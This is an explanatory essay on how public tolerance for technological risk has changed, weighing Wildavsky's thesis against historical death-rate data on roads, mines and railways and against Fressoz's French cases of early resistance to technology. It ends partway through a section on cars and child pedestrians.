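# How public tolerance for technological risk has changed, and how historians and sociologists explain it

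## What would it mean for the public to tolerate less technological risk?

Technological risk is the chance of death, injury or damage from a human-made device, plant or system. Steam boilers, coal mines, railways, cars, pesticides and nuclear reactors all carry it. Risk tolerance is how much of a given danger people will put up with for a given benefit. Engineers and psychologists began trying to measure it in the late 1960s and the 1970s, when governments were starting to face the question "How safe is safe enough?" Historians and sociologists have studied it over longer periods, asking why some dangers provoke an outcry while others pass as part of ordinary life.

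The usual account is that people in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries accepted boiler explosions, deadly mines and lethal roads in return for progress, while their descendants refuse far smaller dangers. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) argued forcefully for a version of this view in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the journal *American Scientist* written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He described a "recent reluctance to face risks" in almost every part of life. He reasoned that real dangers were unlikely to have risen so fast in so many fields at once, so the cause probably lay more in people than in machines. He thought the new attitude amounted to a demand for guarantees before any trial, and that the steam engine could never have met it.

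In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) imagined a visitor from Mars who sees the US government spending billions on safety and concludes that young Americans must be "dropping like flies in the streets". The Martian then learns that from 1870 to 1970 safety from accident and disease rose with almost every increase in industry and wealth. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article Wildavsky wrote with Adam Wildavsky, reports that the American death rate from all accidents has halved since 1900, yet people worry about cancer from chlorinated tap water, which carries a yearly risk of about 0.01 deaths per 100,000 people. Lightning kills at twice that rate and motor vehicles at 1,500 times. The article notes that opponents of such worries speak scornfully of a "riskless society".

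Writers who share the complaint do not all date the change to the same time. *Risks in the Modern World*, an advocacy essay from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, puts it after the 1950s, when American culture "still revered science and technology", and cites a popular television series on science and a bestselling book about microbe hunters. This evidence is thin, because a family could admire scientists on television and still object to a chemical works at the end of the road. But the basic observation was common well beyond free-market circles. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein began their review, *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by remarking that more and more people saw themselves as victims of technology and fewer as its beneficiaries.

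### Four quantities inside one claim

In his letter, Wildavsky treats people's perception of danger and their reluctance to face it as the same thing, but they are different. The law adds another complication.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes a hazard from a risk. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), water on a staircase is a hazard, while the risk combines the likelihood that it will do harm with how bad the harm would be. A British worker's risk of dying in an accident at work, for instance, is below 1 in 100,000 a year. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, which may differ from the death rate. Acceptable risk is the level of danger at which people think further safety is not worth its cost. Permitted risk is the level of danger the law lets somebody expose them to.

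Suppose, for example, that a million people a year ride in a certain make of passenger lift and 100 of them die, a rate of 10 per 100,000. The riders estimate the rate correctly but, knowing what a safer lift would cost, think it should be 5, and some of them complain. The licensing law allows 10. The actual rate, the riders' estimate, the rate they think is right and the legal limit can each change without the others changing.

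| What happens | Actual deaths per 100,000 | Deaths riders believe in | Deaths riders would accept | Deaths the law allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Makers fit better brakes and nobody notices | 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Television shows a lift falling | 10 | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Riders grow richer and would pay more for safety | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Lawmakers tighten the limit, for new lifts only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

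Only the richer riders have raised their standard. But the television pictures would probably also bring in more complaints, so an outsider who counted letters to the lift company could not tell the two cases apart.

A case in which the death rate falls from 10 to 1 while the number of complaints stays level is harder to interpret. The public may have become less tolerant of risk. If riders noticed the improvement and now want a rate of 0.5, they still think the lift is twice as deadly as it should be, and they complain as before. But they may not have noticed, and may still believe the rate is 10 and want 5. The complaints may also have been mainly about something other than deaths, such as getting stuck between floors or distrust of the landlord. Or a new telephone line for complaints could have made angry riders twice as likely to complain while their number fell by half.

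People may be reacting to something other than deaths. In *Risk*, a 1989 guide to controversies over risk, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff observed that few of them are only about the size of a danger. In many, he thought, the danger is a side issue, and people are really disagreeing about who gets the benefits and who holds political power. Slovic and colleagues noted that the accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths and would cause few if any later ones, yet it shook the whole nuclear industry. They suggested that people had treated it as a warning of trouble to come.

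Fischhoff also thought it a mistake to sort risks into "actual" ones, which experts know, and "perceived" ones, which the public imagines, because experts rely on educated guesses wherever the hard evidence runs out. This matters little for boilers or cars, where deaths can be counted, but a great deal for traces of a chemical. Wildavsky and Wildavsky themselves write that the statistical models for low doses give answers thousands of times apart and that scientists have no way to choose among them. Yet their own ranking of tap water as less risky than lightning rests on such a model. They could reply that the model assumes harm at every dose, however small, so the true figure may well be zero. They may be right, but a citizen can doubt the figure without having misunderstood the arithmetic.

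People can also tolerate a risk, in the sense of putting up with it, without finding it acceptable. A miner may think his pit far too dangerous but go down it every morning because his family has to eat. If his grandson can choose other jobs and refuses to work in the pit, the family's tolerance has fallen, even though both men may hold the same opinion of mines.

### What people say, what they do, and what the rules allow

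The most direct way to find out how much risk people consider acceptable is to ask them, and researchers call the result an expressed preference. In the studies that Slovic and colleagues reviewed, people rated how risky various activities were and how risky they ought to be, which measured perceived and acceptable risk separately. Respondents thought current levels were too high for most activities. But a questionnaire does not require people to say what they would give up for more safety. A single survey also cannot show a trend, because people in 1880 might have reported the same gap between perceived and acceptable risk.

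People may also mean more by "risk" than the number of deaths. Slovic and colleagues found that when laypeople estimated yearly deaths, their figures were roughly in line with technical estimates. When the same people rated "risk", their answers also reflected how catastrophic an accident could be and whether it threatened future generations. A technology's risk rating could therefore rise because people had come to care more about these factors, even if they were right about the death toll.

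A revealed preference is an attitude to risk that a researcher infers from what people do, buy or earn. The engineer Chauncey Starr, whose 1969 work Slovic and colleagues describe, compared the risks and benefits of several common activities and industries. He concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people may accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people will accept about 1,000 times more risk from something they choose, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them, such as a food preservative. Later questionnaire studies supported the link between acceptable risk and benefit, but suggested that control, familiarity, fairness and the potential for catastrophe mattered as well as voluntariness.

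Starr's method assumes that society has already found, by trial and error, a nearly ideal balance of risk and benefit. This makes the method circular when applied to the past, because any number of deaths in a Victorian mine counts as acceptable to Victorians simply because it happened. Wages are better evidence, since extra pay for a dangerous job puts a price on the danger. But that price reflects the workers' own view only if they knew how dangerous the job was and could have found another.

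Laws and safety standards are dated, often contain exact figures, and go back well before the first surveys. But they result from contests among legislators, companies, courts and campaigners, in which public opinion is only one influence. Comparisons between rules can also mislead badly. Wildavsky and Wildavsky describe a US Environmental Protection Agency threshold for factory discharges of one additional death per million people over a lifetime of exposure, a number that goes back to an attempt by food and drug regulators to find a figure equivalent to zero. Their motor vehicle rate of 15 deaths per 100,000 people a year adds up, over 70 years, to about one death for every 95 people, some 10,000 times the factory threshold. This does not show that Americans accept 10,000 times more danger from cars than from factories. The factory figure is a limit that officials chose for a hypothetical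 person who spends a lifetime next to the plant, while the road figure is a count of actual deaths.

A rule can even become stricter when neither its wording nor public attitudes have changed. A ban on any detectable trace of a poison, for example, tightens each time chemists build a more sensitive instrument.

For most of the period that the usual account covers, researchers have only rules and behaviour to go on. George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion brought regular national polling to American newspapers, and the Gallup organization dates its first release to 20 October 1935. Before the polls of the mid-1930s, according to PBS's *George Gallup and the Scientific Opinion Poll*, nobody could have said with any certainty what Americans thought even of their government's growing role in their lives. Comparing the age of boilers with the present therefore means comparing a public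 that was never polled with one that has been polled for decades. Evidence about the earlier public has to come from strikes, petitions, jury verdicts, newspapers, pay and statutes, and much of it comes from people who had the education, the time or the lawyer to leave a record. Everyone else's silence could mean that they accepted the risks, did not know about them or had resigned themselves to them.

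Searching old documents for the word "risk" would not solve this. Itzen and Müller (2016), in *Risk as a Category of Analysis for a Social History*, trace the word to fourteenth-century Italian merchants, who probably coined it for uncertain business deals, and list its later meanings. Economists use it for a calculable probability and German lawyers for a weaker form of danger, while in everyday speech it can mean any threat and sometimes an opportunity. The two historians also report that several of their colleagues reject the idea that only modern societies argued about risk. The same colleagues reject dating the "risk society" to the 1970s and 1980s. The sociologist Ulrich Beck used that term for a society whose main conflicts concern dangers that its own technology creates.

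### The safest or the riskiest of times

In the 1980s the argument about public timidity became mixed up with an argument about whether life was getting safer. A committee of scholars set out both sides in *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), a report for the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science.

Those who believed they lived in the safest period in history pointed to life expectancy, which had risen throughout the century even as industry produced more chemicals. They added that many of the substances people feared had replaced more dangerous ones. Chlorinated solvents may cause cancer, but they replaced solvents that caught fire and burned people to death. Chlorine in the water supply exposes people to a weak carcinogen but protects them from typhoid, which killed about 27 Americans per 100,000 a year around 1900 and almost none by 1950.

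The gain in life expectancy is good evidence that industrial societies are healthier, but weaker evidence that their technologies are less dangerous. Much of the gain came from more infants surviving, as the committee acknowledged, and much of the rest from a decline in infections such as tuberculosis and pneumonia. A technology could have become somewhat deadlier in the same decades without noticeably affecting the average.

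People who thought these the riskiest of times replied that life expectancy was the wrong measure. They argued that some damage was appearing first in ecosystems and the atmosphere, citing the discovery that manufactured gases were destroying the ozone layer, and that scientists had barely studied how hazards act in combination. Their main point was that a rare catastrophe cannot appear in a mortality table before it happens. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose one plant kills 10 people every year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 5,000. The second plant kills 5 people a year on average, half as many as the first, but it has about a 90 percent chance of going a century without a death. The neighbours can therefore learn little from a clean record about the danger that worries them. This reasoning does not help determine whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in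 a million, and the committee admitted that nobody had a reliable figure for nuclear plants.

Both sides could be right, since one was counting deaths so far and the other was considering the worst that might happen. The committee judged that the available evidence could not settle the dispute, and suspected that it was fundamentally about which dangers people most want to avoid and what kind of lives they want to lead. The dispute poses a problem for Wildavsky, who thought it unlikely that danger had risen quickly in many fields at once and inferred that people had changed. If the worst possible accident had become more severe while yearly deaths fell, people with the same standards as their grandparents might reasonably have objected more.

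The committee had little doubt that conflict over technological hazards had grown substantially in the roughly thirty years before 1989. It saw this in the burst of environmental laws around 1970, the opposition to nuclear power, and the public's continued support for environmental regulation under a president committed to cutting it. But conflict requires the means to fight as well as a grievance, and in those years Americans had gained new agencies to petition and new campaign groups that could take a company to court.

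## How dangerous were earlier technologies compared with today's?

American agencies have counts of deaths on roads, on railways and in mines that go back a century or more. Deaths fell a great deal on most measures, but a poorly chosen measure can make the fall look ten times larger than it was, or make it look like a rise.

### Roads, mines and railways

The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) begins with 36 deaths in 1900, when the United States had 8,000 registered vehicles. In 1921, 13,253 people died in about 55 billion miles of driving, or 24 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. By 2024 the rate was 1.19. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the year at 36,640 deaths and a rate of 1.10, about one twenty-second of the 1921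 rate. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, though the second half of the year is usually deadlier.

The early mileage figures are rough. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* dates the first estimate of miles driven to 1923, so the federal mileages for earlier years are presumably later reconstructions. For 1923, the council, a non-profit safety body, gives a death rate of 18.65, while the Federal Highway Administration gives 21.02. That difference is small compared with a twentyfold fall. The choice of starting year matters more, because the federal rate rises from 23 in 1904 to 45 in 1909, which makes the fall since 1909 about twice as large as the fall since 1904.

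The number of people exposed to the risk is better known for coal mining. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* lists both the number of miners and the number of accidental deaths for each year. In 1910, accidents killed 2,821 of 725,030 miners, or 3.9 per 1,000. In 2025, they killed 8 of 62,246, or 0.13 per 1,000.

| Year | Road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Coal mining deaths per 1,000 miners |
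|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 44.66 | 3.89 |
| 1930 | 15.12 | 3.20 |
| 1950 | 7.24 | 1.33 |
| 1970 | 4.85 | 1.80 |
| 1990 | 2.08 | 0.39 |
| 2010 | 1.11 | 0.35 |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 0.13 |

Driving became three times safer per mile between 1910 and 1930, while mining became only slightly safer. Between 1950 and 1970, mining became more dangerous.

The danger of coal mining depended on how the coal was mined. From 1900 to 1904, American miners of bituminous (soft) coal died at a rate of 3.53 per 1,000 a year and British miners at 1.28, according to the historian Mark Aldrich in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. British coal was deep and expensive, so miners propped up the roof with waste rock to take out nearly all of the coal, and they worked close together where a supervisor could see them. American coal was cheap and near the surface. Miners there left pillars of coal to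 hold up the roof, worked alone in separate rooms and did much more blasting. MSHA's figures imply that, apart from 1949, American coal miners did not have a year as safe as the British average of 1900–1904 until 1971.

MSHA's *Metal/Nonmetal Fatalities for 1900 through 2025* lists 883 deaths for 1911 but gives no count of miners until 1931, so it can't be used to calculate death rates for earlier years. The rate in these mines fell from 1.4 deaths per 1,000 workers in 1931 to 0.09 in 2025. Part of that fall is due to a change in 1973, when MSHA began counting office workers at mine sites, who face less danger than miners.

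Aldrich reports 2.5 deaths per 1,000 workers on American railways in 1901, against 0.89 in Britain. The American average included station staff as well as trainmen, who coupled freight cars and rode on top of them to work the brakes, and trainmen died at a rate of 7.35 per 1,000. The National Safety Council's *Railroad Deaths and Injuries* lists eight employees killed on duty in 2024. Average employment was 198,000 the following year, according to the Railroad Retirement Board's *Average Railroad Employment* (2026), so the rate was about 0.04 per 1,000, a sixtieth of the 1901 rate. Most of that fall came before 1990, when the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Fatalities and Injuries of On-Duty Railroad Employees* lists 40 deaths in 554 million hours of work, or roughly 0.14 per 1,000 people working 2,000 hours each.

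For American work as a whole, *Improvements in Workplace Safety*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives 61 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1913 and 4 in 1997, though the counting methods differ. Workers moved from mines and farms to shops and offices, but this explains little of the decline between 1940 and 1980, the one period economists have analyzed this way. *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (Costa and Kahn 2003) found that at least 82 percent of the decline in those years came from jobs growing safer within each industry.

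### Dams, bridges and aircraft

Construction has no comparable century-long record of death rates. Costa and Kahn found that construction workers died at ten times the rate of factory workers in 1940 and three times the rate in 1980. Factories became safer over the same period, so construction's death rate fell even faster than theirs. The CDC put the average at 15.2 deaths per 100,000 construction workers a year from 1980 to 1995.

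Popular comparisons often set a famous structure, such as Hoover Dam or the Golden Gate Bridge, beside a recent one. A death toll is nearly useless for this without the number of workers, the years they spent on the job and a rule about whom to count. Two people can honestly give different totals for the same dam, depending on whether they include deaths from heat or pneumonia in the camp, deaths among subcontractors' workers, or deaths in crashes on the way to the site.

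Even when deaths are counted accurately, the number on any one project depends partly on luck. Suppose a modern project employs 3,000 people for five years, or 15,000 worker-years. At CDC's average rate, one would expect 2.3 deaths, but a project with exactly that average danger would still have about a 10 percent chance of finishing without any. The absence of deaths on one bridge is therefore weak evidence that its builders were unusually careful, and national rates are a much better guide to danger than the death count of any landmark.

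Aircraft safety is hard to compare per mile because flights differ in length. Much of the danger in a flight comes from take-off and landing, which happen once each regardless of distance. If one flight in five million ended in a fatal crash, whatever its length, a 3,000-mile flight would look ten times safer per mile than a 300-mile one, though passengers on both would have the same chance of dying. If airlines replaced short flights with long ones, deaths per passenger mile would fall without making anyone who boarded a plane safer. Deaths per flight are the right measure for someone deciding whether to board, while deaths per mile are better for someone choosing between flying and driving to the same city.

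### Choosing what to divide by

The same difficulty affects roads, where the Federal Highway Administration's figures allow several answers for the same two years.

| Road deaths | 1921 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 million vehicle miles | 24.08 | 1.19 | 20 times lower |
| Per 100,000 registered vehicles | 126.30 | 13.19 | 10 times lower |
| Per 1,000 miles of road | 4.19 | 9.33 | 2 times higher |
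| Total | 13,253 | 39,254 | 3 times higher |

All four rows are correct. The top two differ because the average vehicle now covers about 11,000 miles a year, twice as far as in 1921. A driver planning a trip cares about the first row. Parents whose house fronts a main road may reasonably care more about the third, which shows no improvement over the century. Deaths per mile alone therefore don't show that people who complain about traffic are irrational.

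Total deaths exaggerate safety gains when an industry shrinks. American coal mining deaths fell from 2,821 in 1910 to 8 in 2025, a factor of about 350. But the number of miners also fell, by a factor of almost 12, so the danger to each miner fell about thirtyfold. PBS published a chart of deaths in mines and on railways whose compilers acknowledged that they had not adjusted for the declining workforce, so it also overstates how much safer the work became.

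The choice of whose deaths to count matters as much. In the year to June 1904, American railways killed 3,632 employees, 441 passengers and 5,105 trespassers (people on railway property without permission). The National Safety Council counted eight employees on duty, two passengers and 663 trespassers killed in 2024, with most of the other deaths at road crossings. Employee deaths fell by a factor of about 450, and trespasser deaths by a factor of less than eight. The modern count excludes suicides, which the old one may have included, so the fall among trespassers could be even smaller.

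### The mines of 1910 with the miners of 2025

Coal mining killed 2,821 of 725,030 miners in 1910, or 3.89 per 1,000. At that rate, 242 of the 62,246 miners working in 2025 would have died that year, compared with the 8 who did.

A man who worked in the pits for 30 years at the 1910 death rate had about a one in nine chance of dying in an accident there. At the 2025 rate, the chance over 30 years is about one in 260.

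The CDC did a similar calculation for all American workers and found that the risks of 1933 would have killed about 40,000 more of them in 1997. These calculations assume that the same number of people would have been exposed at the older level of risk, which is reasonable for a small workforce but not for roads. At the 1910 rate of 44.66 deaths per 100 million miles, driving the 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2024 would have killed about 1.47 million people. Long before deaths reached that level, people would have driven less, demanded better roads and cars, or both. Americans drive so much partly because driving has become safer, so the calculation shows how far the death rate has fallen and is not an estimate of lives saved.

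### Disasters and survivors

Average death rates hide rare catastrophes, and the rate for a single year can exaggerate them. In December 1907 the deadliest coal mining disaster in American history, an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed a reported 362 men and boys, though unofficial estimates exceeded 500. That year's death rate, 4.8 per 1,000 miners, is the highest in MSHA's table. But explosions caused only 36 percent of that year's deaths in bituminous mines, according to the CDC. Over the long run, falling roofs and walls have killed more miners than anything else, usually a few at a time.

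Chance distorts modern figures more because there are so few deaths. The first table above seems to show almost no progress in mining from 1990 to 2010 because 2010 was a bad year, with 48 deaths. There were 18 the year before and 20 the year after, and the rate in both those years was about 0.14 per 1,000 or a little lower.

The choice of examples can also skew the comparison. People usually compare technologies that still exist, some of which lasted because engineers made them safer, while many of the worst practices have no modern counterpart. In 1889, coupling cars by hand, which required stepping between them as they moved, killed 1.73 of every 1,000 American trainmen. Automatic couplers largely eliminated this work. Comparing whole railways then and now captures that improvement, but comparing only the jobs that exist in both periods misses it.

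Other writers choose extreme examples. CDC notes that 195 steelworkers died in accidents in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from July 1906 to June 1907, compared with 17 in the whole country in 1997. But the county was the center of the steel industry, and neither count comes with the number of steelworkers, so the figures can't be converted to death rates. Aldrich's rates are less dramatic but more informative. Deaths per million hours worked in steel fell from 0.40 in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39, a drop of about two-thirds.

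### Does a lower death rate mean lower tolerance?

Americans who drove, mined coal or worked on the railways early in the twentieth century faced roughly 30 to 60 times the risk, per mile or per worker, that people face in the same activities today.

Death rates fall for many reasons unrelated to attitudes, so the higher rates of the past do not show that Americans then minded danger less. Aldrich attributes part of the decline to electric motors replacing dangerous systems for transmitting power through factories, fewer workers being new to their jobs, and coal companies moving from underground to strip mining. Aldrich also found that safety got worse in economic booms, when firms ran at full capacity and hired new workers, but workers are unlikely to have cared less about injury in those periods. The road death rate per mile rose by 28 percent between 2014 and 2021 and then fell almost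 back to its 2014 level, but public tolerance for road deaths is similarly unlikely to have risen and fallen with it.

Several familiar dangers increased in the 1960s, which also raises a difficulty for Wildavsky's view that real dangers were unlikely to have risen in many fields at once. Road deaths rose from 36,285 in 1961 to a peak of 55,600 in 1972, and deaths per mile also rose in the first half of the 1960s. Injuries in manufacturing went from 12.0 to 15.2 per million hours worked between 1960 and 1970, and the death rate in coal mining was slightly higher at the end of the decade than at the start. The National Research Council committee placed the growth of conflict over technology in roughly the same period. Most of that conflict concerned pollution and nuclear power, so car crashes and factory injuries cannot explain it, but an American in 1970 who felt that machines had recently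 become more dangerous had some evidence for it.

People today still seem to accept some dangers. In 2024, US road crashes killed 16 people, including passengers and pedestrians, for every 100,000 licensed drivers. Accidents in coal mining, long known as dangerous work, killed 15 of every 100,000 miners. Road crashes killed more than 100 people a day, yet Americans drove more miles than the year before.

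## Did earlier generations accept these dangers willingly?

High death rates show the dangers people lived with, but people might not have agreed to those dangers. In *Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century* (2007) and later work, the French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz examined disputes over new technologies in France and Britain between about 1750 and 1860, when people supposedly accepted danger as necessary for progress. He repeatedly found some who saw the danger, described it in detail and tried to stop it. Fressoz was arguing against Beck, who thought such conflicts were new in the late twentieth century, but these cases are an equal problem for Wildavsky.

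### Smallpox

Eighteenth-century doctors could protect people from smallpox by inoculation, which meant putting matter from a patient's sores into a cut in a healthy person's skin. Most people who were inoculated had a mild case and were then immune for life, but a few died, and anyone inoculated could infect others. In July 1722 the London preacher Edmund Massey condemned inoculation as a diabolical attempt to banish providence from the world. French writers on both sides of the inoculation debate often cited his sermon, according to the medical humanities journal Hektoen International (2021).

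In 1760 Daniel Bernoulli calculated that inoculating everyone against smallpox would add about three years to the average life. Jean d'Alembert thought that this was the state's point of view and that a citizen might see things differently. Fressoz (2025) repeats d'Alembert's imaginary example in *Variole, retour sur 2 siècles d'inoculation et de vaccination*. People live 50 years on average, and inoculation kills one in five but guarantees everyone else a life of 100 years. Inoculating every infant would raise the average life to 80 years, an enormous gain for the state, but d'Alembert doubted that any citizen would be brave or rash enough to take the chance.

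In June 1763, the Parlement of Paris, the city's chief law court, temporarily restricted inoculation during an outbreak that some people blamed on the practice. It also asked the faculties of medicine and theology for their opinions. The court had a reason to intervene even if every patient was willing, because patients could infect neighbours who had not consented.

Around 1800 doctors began to replace inoculation with vaccination, which used cowpox, a milder disease of cattle. According to the University of Lausanne, a committee of doctors, scientists and notables launched vaccination in France in May 1800 with money from private subscribers. Fressoz, in *Disparitions*, points out that the idea of risk ran throughout the inoculation debates of 1750 to 1770 but was missing from the vaccine disputes around 1800. The vaccine committee instead told the public that vaccination protected with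 certainty and carried no danger. Doctors passed the vaccine from arm to arm, and they kept up the supply by using foundlings, who had no parents to object.

Opponents answered that nobody could know the long-term effects. Inoculation at least gave people a familiar disease, while doctors had almost no experience of cowpox in humans. The Berlin physician Marcus Herz told the French committee in 1802 that even 100,000 trials could not settle the matter, because harm might take years to appear. He wanted doctors to stop, watch the people they had already vaccinated for eight or ten years, publish the results, perhaps vaccinate another 100,000, and wait a generation before vaccinating everyone. A French doctor named Vaumes warned that vaccination could spread syphilis. In 1806 he privately asked the interior minister for a jury of honourable men with no medical training, since every doctor had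 already taken a side.

A great many people would have died under Herz's plan, and vaccination eventually eradicated smallpox. Vaumes was partly right, because doctors later confirmed that arm-to-arm vaccination had given some people syphilis. Both men took danger seriously, and Herz's timetable was more cautious than those of most modern drug trials.

### A gasholder near the boulevards

Parisian entrepreneurs began to copy London's gas lighting around 1820. In the fashionable Faubourg Poissonnière, the engineer Pauwels built a gasholder (an iron vessel for storing gas) with a capacity of 200,000 cubic feet. It was ten times the size of the largest in London, where engineers had far more experience. An English engineer told the House of Commons that the Paris gasholder must be almost impossible to control.

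The neighbours fought it hard. *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* (Fressoz, 2014) describes their leader, Baron Walckenaer, as an influential official and a member of the Institut, France's national academy. Walckenaer admitted that an explosion was improbable but argued that its consequences would be too great for the city to accept any uncertainty. This is an argument for precaution, which means restricting an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. One petition asked, "who knows the exact measure of this probability?" The opponents added that insurers would cover neither their houses nor the gasholder. They also recalled the 1794 explosion of the Grenelle gunpowder factory, which had caused more than a thousand casualties in Paris.

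The gasholder's opponents probably had other motives too. The shareholders included prominent liberals and the former police chief who had authorised the gasholder, and by 1823 their political enemies, the ultra-royalists, were in power. Owners of expensive houses also had property values to protect. But the opponents argued mainly that the gasholder was dangerous, presumably because they expected officials and readers to take danger seriously.

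In September 1823 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, cancelled the permit. The government then asked the Academy of Sciences for a report. The Academy had already helped to develop gas lighting, and some of its members had invested in it. The official in charge asked about the dangers "and their remedies", and nobody considered taking the gasholder down. The academicians copied many of their precautions from English engineers and others from Pauwels's own plant. Civil servants and businessmen then struck out the measures that needed constant supervision, such as checking for leaks with soapy water, and kept those that an inspector could check in one visit, such as a second suspension chain.

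Neighbours tried to have one gasholder removed, and the government responded in 1824 with rules that set no limit on size and allowed gasworks among houses anywhere in France.

### Acid fumes around Marseille

The chemical industry had gone through something similar a decade earlier. Around 1809 French manufacturers began using a new process to make soda, which soap and glass makers needed. It gave off about a tonne of hydrochloric acid vapour for every two tonnes of soda. In Rouen the prefect, the government's chief local official, received hundreds of complaints. Fressoz (2013), in *Payer pour polluer* (Paying to Pollute), traces the government's response to Jean-Antoine Chaptal, a chemist, manufacturer and former interior minister. Chaptal complained in 1804 that no investor could feel safe while a simple police magistrate could ruin him.

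A decree of October 1810 solved Chaptal's problem. Factories had to go through an inquiry to get a permit, but once they had one, neighbours could no longer get them closed simply by complaining. Neighbours who suffered damage could sue for money in the civil courts.

The people who drafted the decree probably didn't foresee how well people near Marseille would use those courts. In 1816 farmers threatened to burn down the soda works, and the prefect jailed the leaders and sent police to guard the buildings. The opponents then turned to lawyers. Some lawyers sent agents into the countryside to persuade farmers to sue, and advanced the costs of a case in return for a share of the damages. When the prefect held an inquiry in 1824, more than 700 people gave evidence. In the village of Septêmes only 22 of the 104 landowners stayed silent, and Fressoz thinks those 22 were mostly smallholders who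 needed work from the factories.

Claims about health failed. Opponents searched parish registers for evidence that more people were dying, but they could not prove the cause, and the manufacturers replied that deaths in Septêmes had actually fallen. Claims about trees, crops and views were much more successful. From 1822 judges in Marseille and Aix awarded compensation for lost harvests, for the fall in the value of land, and for the lost pleasure of living there. The manufacturers also had to pay the court's experts, who charged by the session. In one case the experts' report cost 2,993 francs, while the farmer was awarded 40 francs a year to cover the cost of washing his clothes elsewhere.

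The national courts ended most of this in 1827 by limiting compensation to material damage. By then, however, the interior minister had given the manufacturers a year to trap the vapour or close, and one of them, Rougier, had managed to trap it by running it through 600 metres of covered trench in limestone, which absorbed the acid. Experts reported that grass grew again beside the chimneys. But the trenches were expensive and cut output by about a third, so factories used them only where neighbours went on suing, and the fumes continued elsewhere.

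People who knew the law were best placed to refuse. One of the largest landowners in Septêmes, a judge in the court at Aix, kept the experts at work on one of his cases for four years, until a new president replaced his friend at the head of the court.

In *Modernity and the Climate Crisis*, an extract from his book *Happy Apocalypse*, Fressoz calls this process "disinhibition", in which people first contemplate a danger and then find a way to treat it as normal. He argues that safety rules, expert committees and compensation reduced some dangers but also made it possible to carry on. In a passage quoted in Gralla's review of *Happy Apocalypse*, he says that society discusses a technology only after the first complaints or accidents, when it is already in place. Vaccination fits this claim poorly, since Herz and others raised doubts within a few years of its invention. The gasholder's neighbours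 also objected before any explosion there, though not before Pauwels had started building.

### A bestseller about the end of the world

Some people went further and objected to how society adopted new technology in general. Eugène Huzar, a French lawyer who had also studied medicine, traced his ideas to seeing an experiment with solid carbon dioxide explode and kill the experimenter. His book *La Fin du monde par la science*, which predicted that science would end the world, came out in April 1855, a month before a Universal Exhibition of machinery opened in Paris. He published a longer sequel, *L'Arbre de la science* (The Tree of Knowledge), in 1857.

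Huzar favoured progress and expected it to accelerate, but he worried that scientists learn by experiment, and so only after the event. He thought that people's mistakes would grow with their powers, until eventually they made one that nobody survived. Railways had already changed accidents from individual deaths into collective ones. His predictions varied in accuracy. He suggested that billions of tons of carbon dioxide from coal might disturb the planet within a century or two, but also that mining might shift the earth's axis.

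He proposed that anyone who wanted to dig a canal between two oceans or clear a forest should first have to show that it was harmless. A world council of scientists, kept informed by telegraph, would license large projects. Wildavsky complained in 1979 that people had begun to demand guarantees before any trial, but this Frenchman had already demanded them in 1857.

Huzar's first book had gone through three editions by 1865. Fressoz says every major French periodical reviewed it and most praised it highly, while Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words* gave it a long and less friendly notice. At least one of the glowing quotations comes from Huzar's own sequel, and an author would naturally choose the most favorable reviews to quote. Reviewers could also enjoy a book about the apocalypse without wanting anything to change. Five million people went to the exhibition Huzar was protesting.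 Some of them may have read him, but nobody knows how many agreed with him.

In *Aux risques du passé*, a review of Fressoz's *Happy Apocalypse*, the sociologist Yannick Barthe (2012) accepted that earlier societies had worried about technology. But he thought Fressoz was vague about who had pushed it through and underrated how thoroughly people now question everything from experts to public consultations. Barthe wrote that society may always have reflected on its dangers, but that it has come to do so more. Fressoz replied that he had named those responsible, including Chaptal and the Paris health council. He cited the rush for shale gas and a string of failed climate summits as evidence that this reflection achieves little. He added that he had never meant that nothing had changed, and that he wanted sociologists to be more exact about what had.

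Fressoz's reply doesn't really answer Barthe. A society may become more critical without becoming more effective, and examples of people objecting can't show how common objections were. Archives preserve the petitions and lawsuits of people who objected, while people who liked the new gas lamps had no reason to write to the prefect. Siegfried Evens (2025), reviewing *Happy Apocalypse* in *Technology and Culture*, likewise praised the depth of its evidence but criticised its broader claims and narrow geography.

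### Cars and children

The car affected nearly everyone in American cities, and the historian Peter Norton describes its arrival there in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Before the car, people walked wherever they liked in city streets, and children played there. Most people thought a driver who hit a child was plainly in the wrong. In the early 1920s, most of the people killed in road accidents in cities were pedestrians, many of them children.

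People protested traffic deaths publicly and often furiously. In 1922 Baltimore put up a monument to the children who had died in accidents the year before, and in New York about a thousand children marched to represent that city's dead. Judges and newspapers attacked drivers as killers. In Cincinnati in 1923, about 42,000 people signed a petition for a local law requiring every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour.

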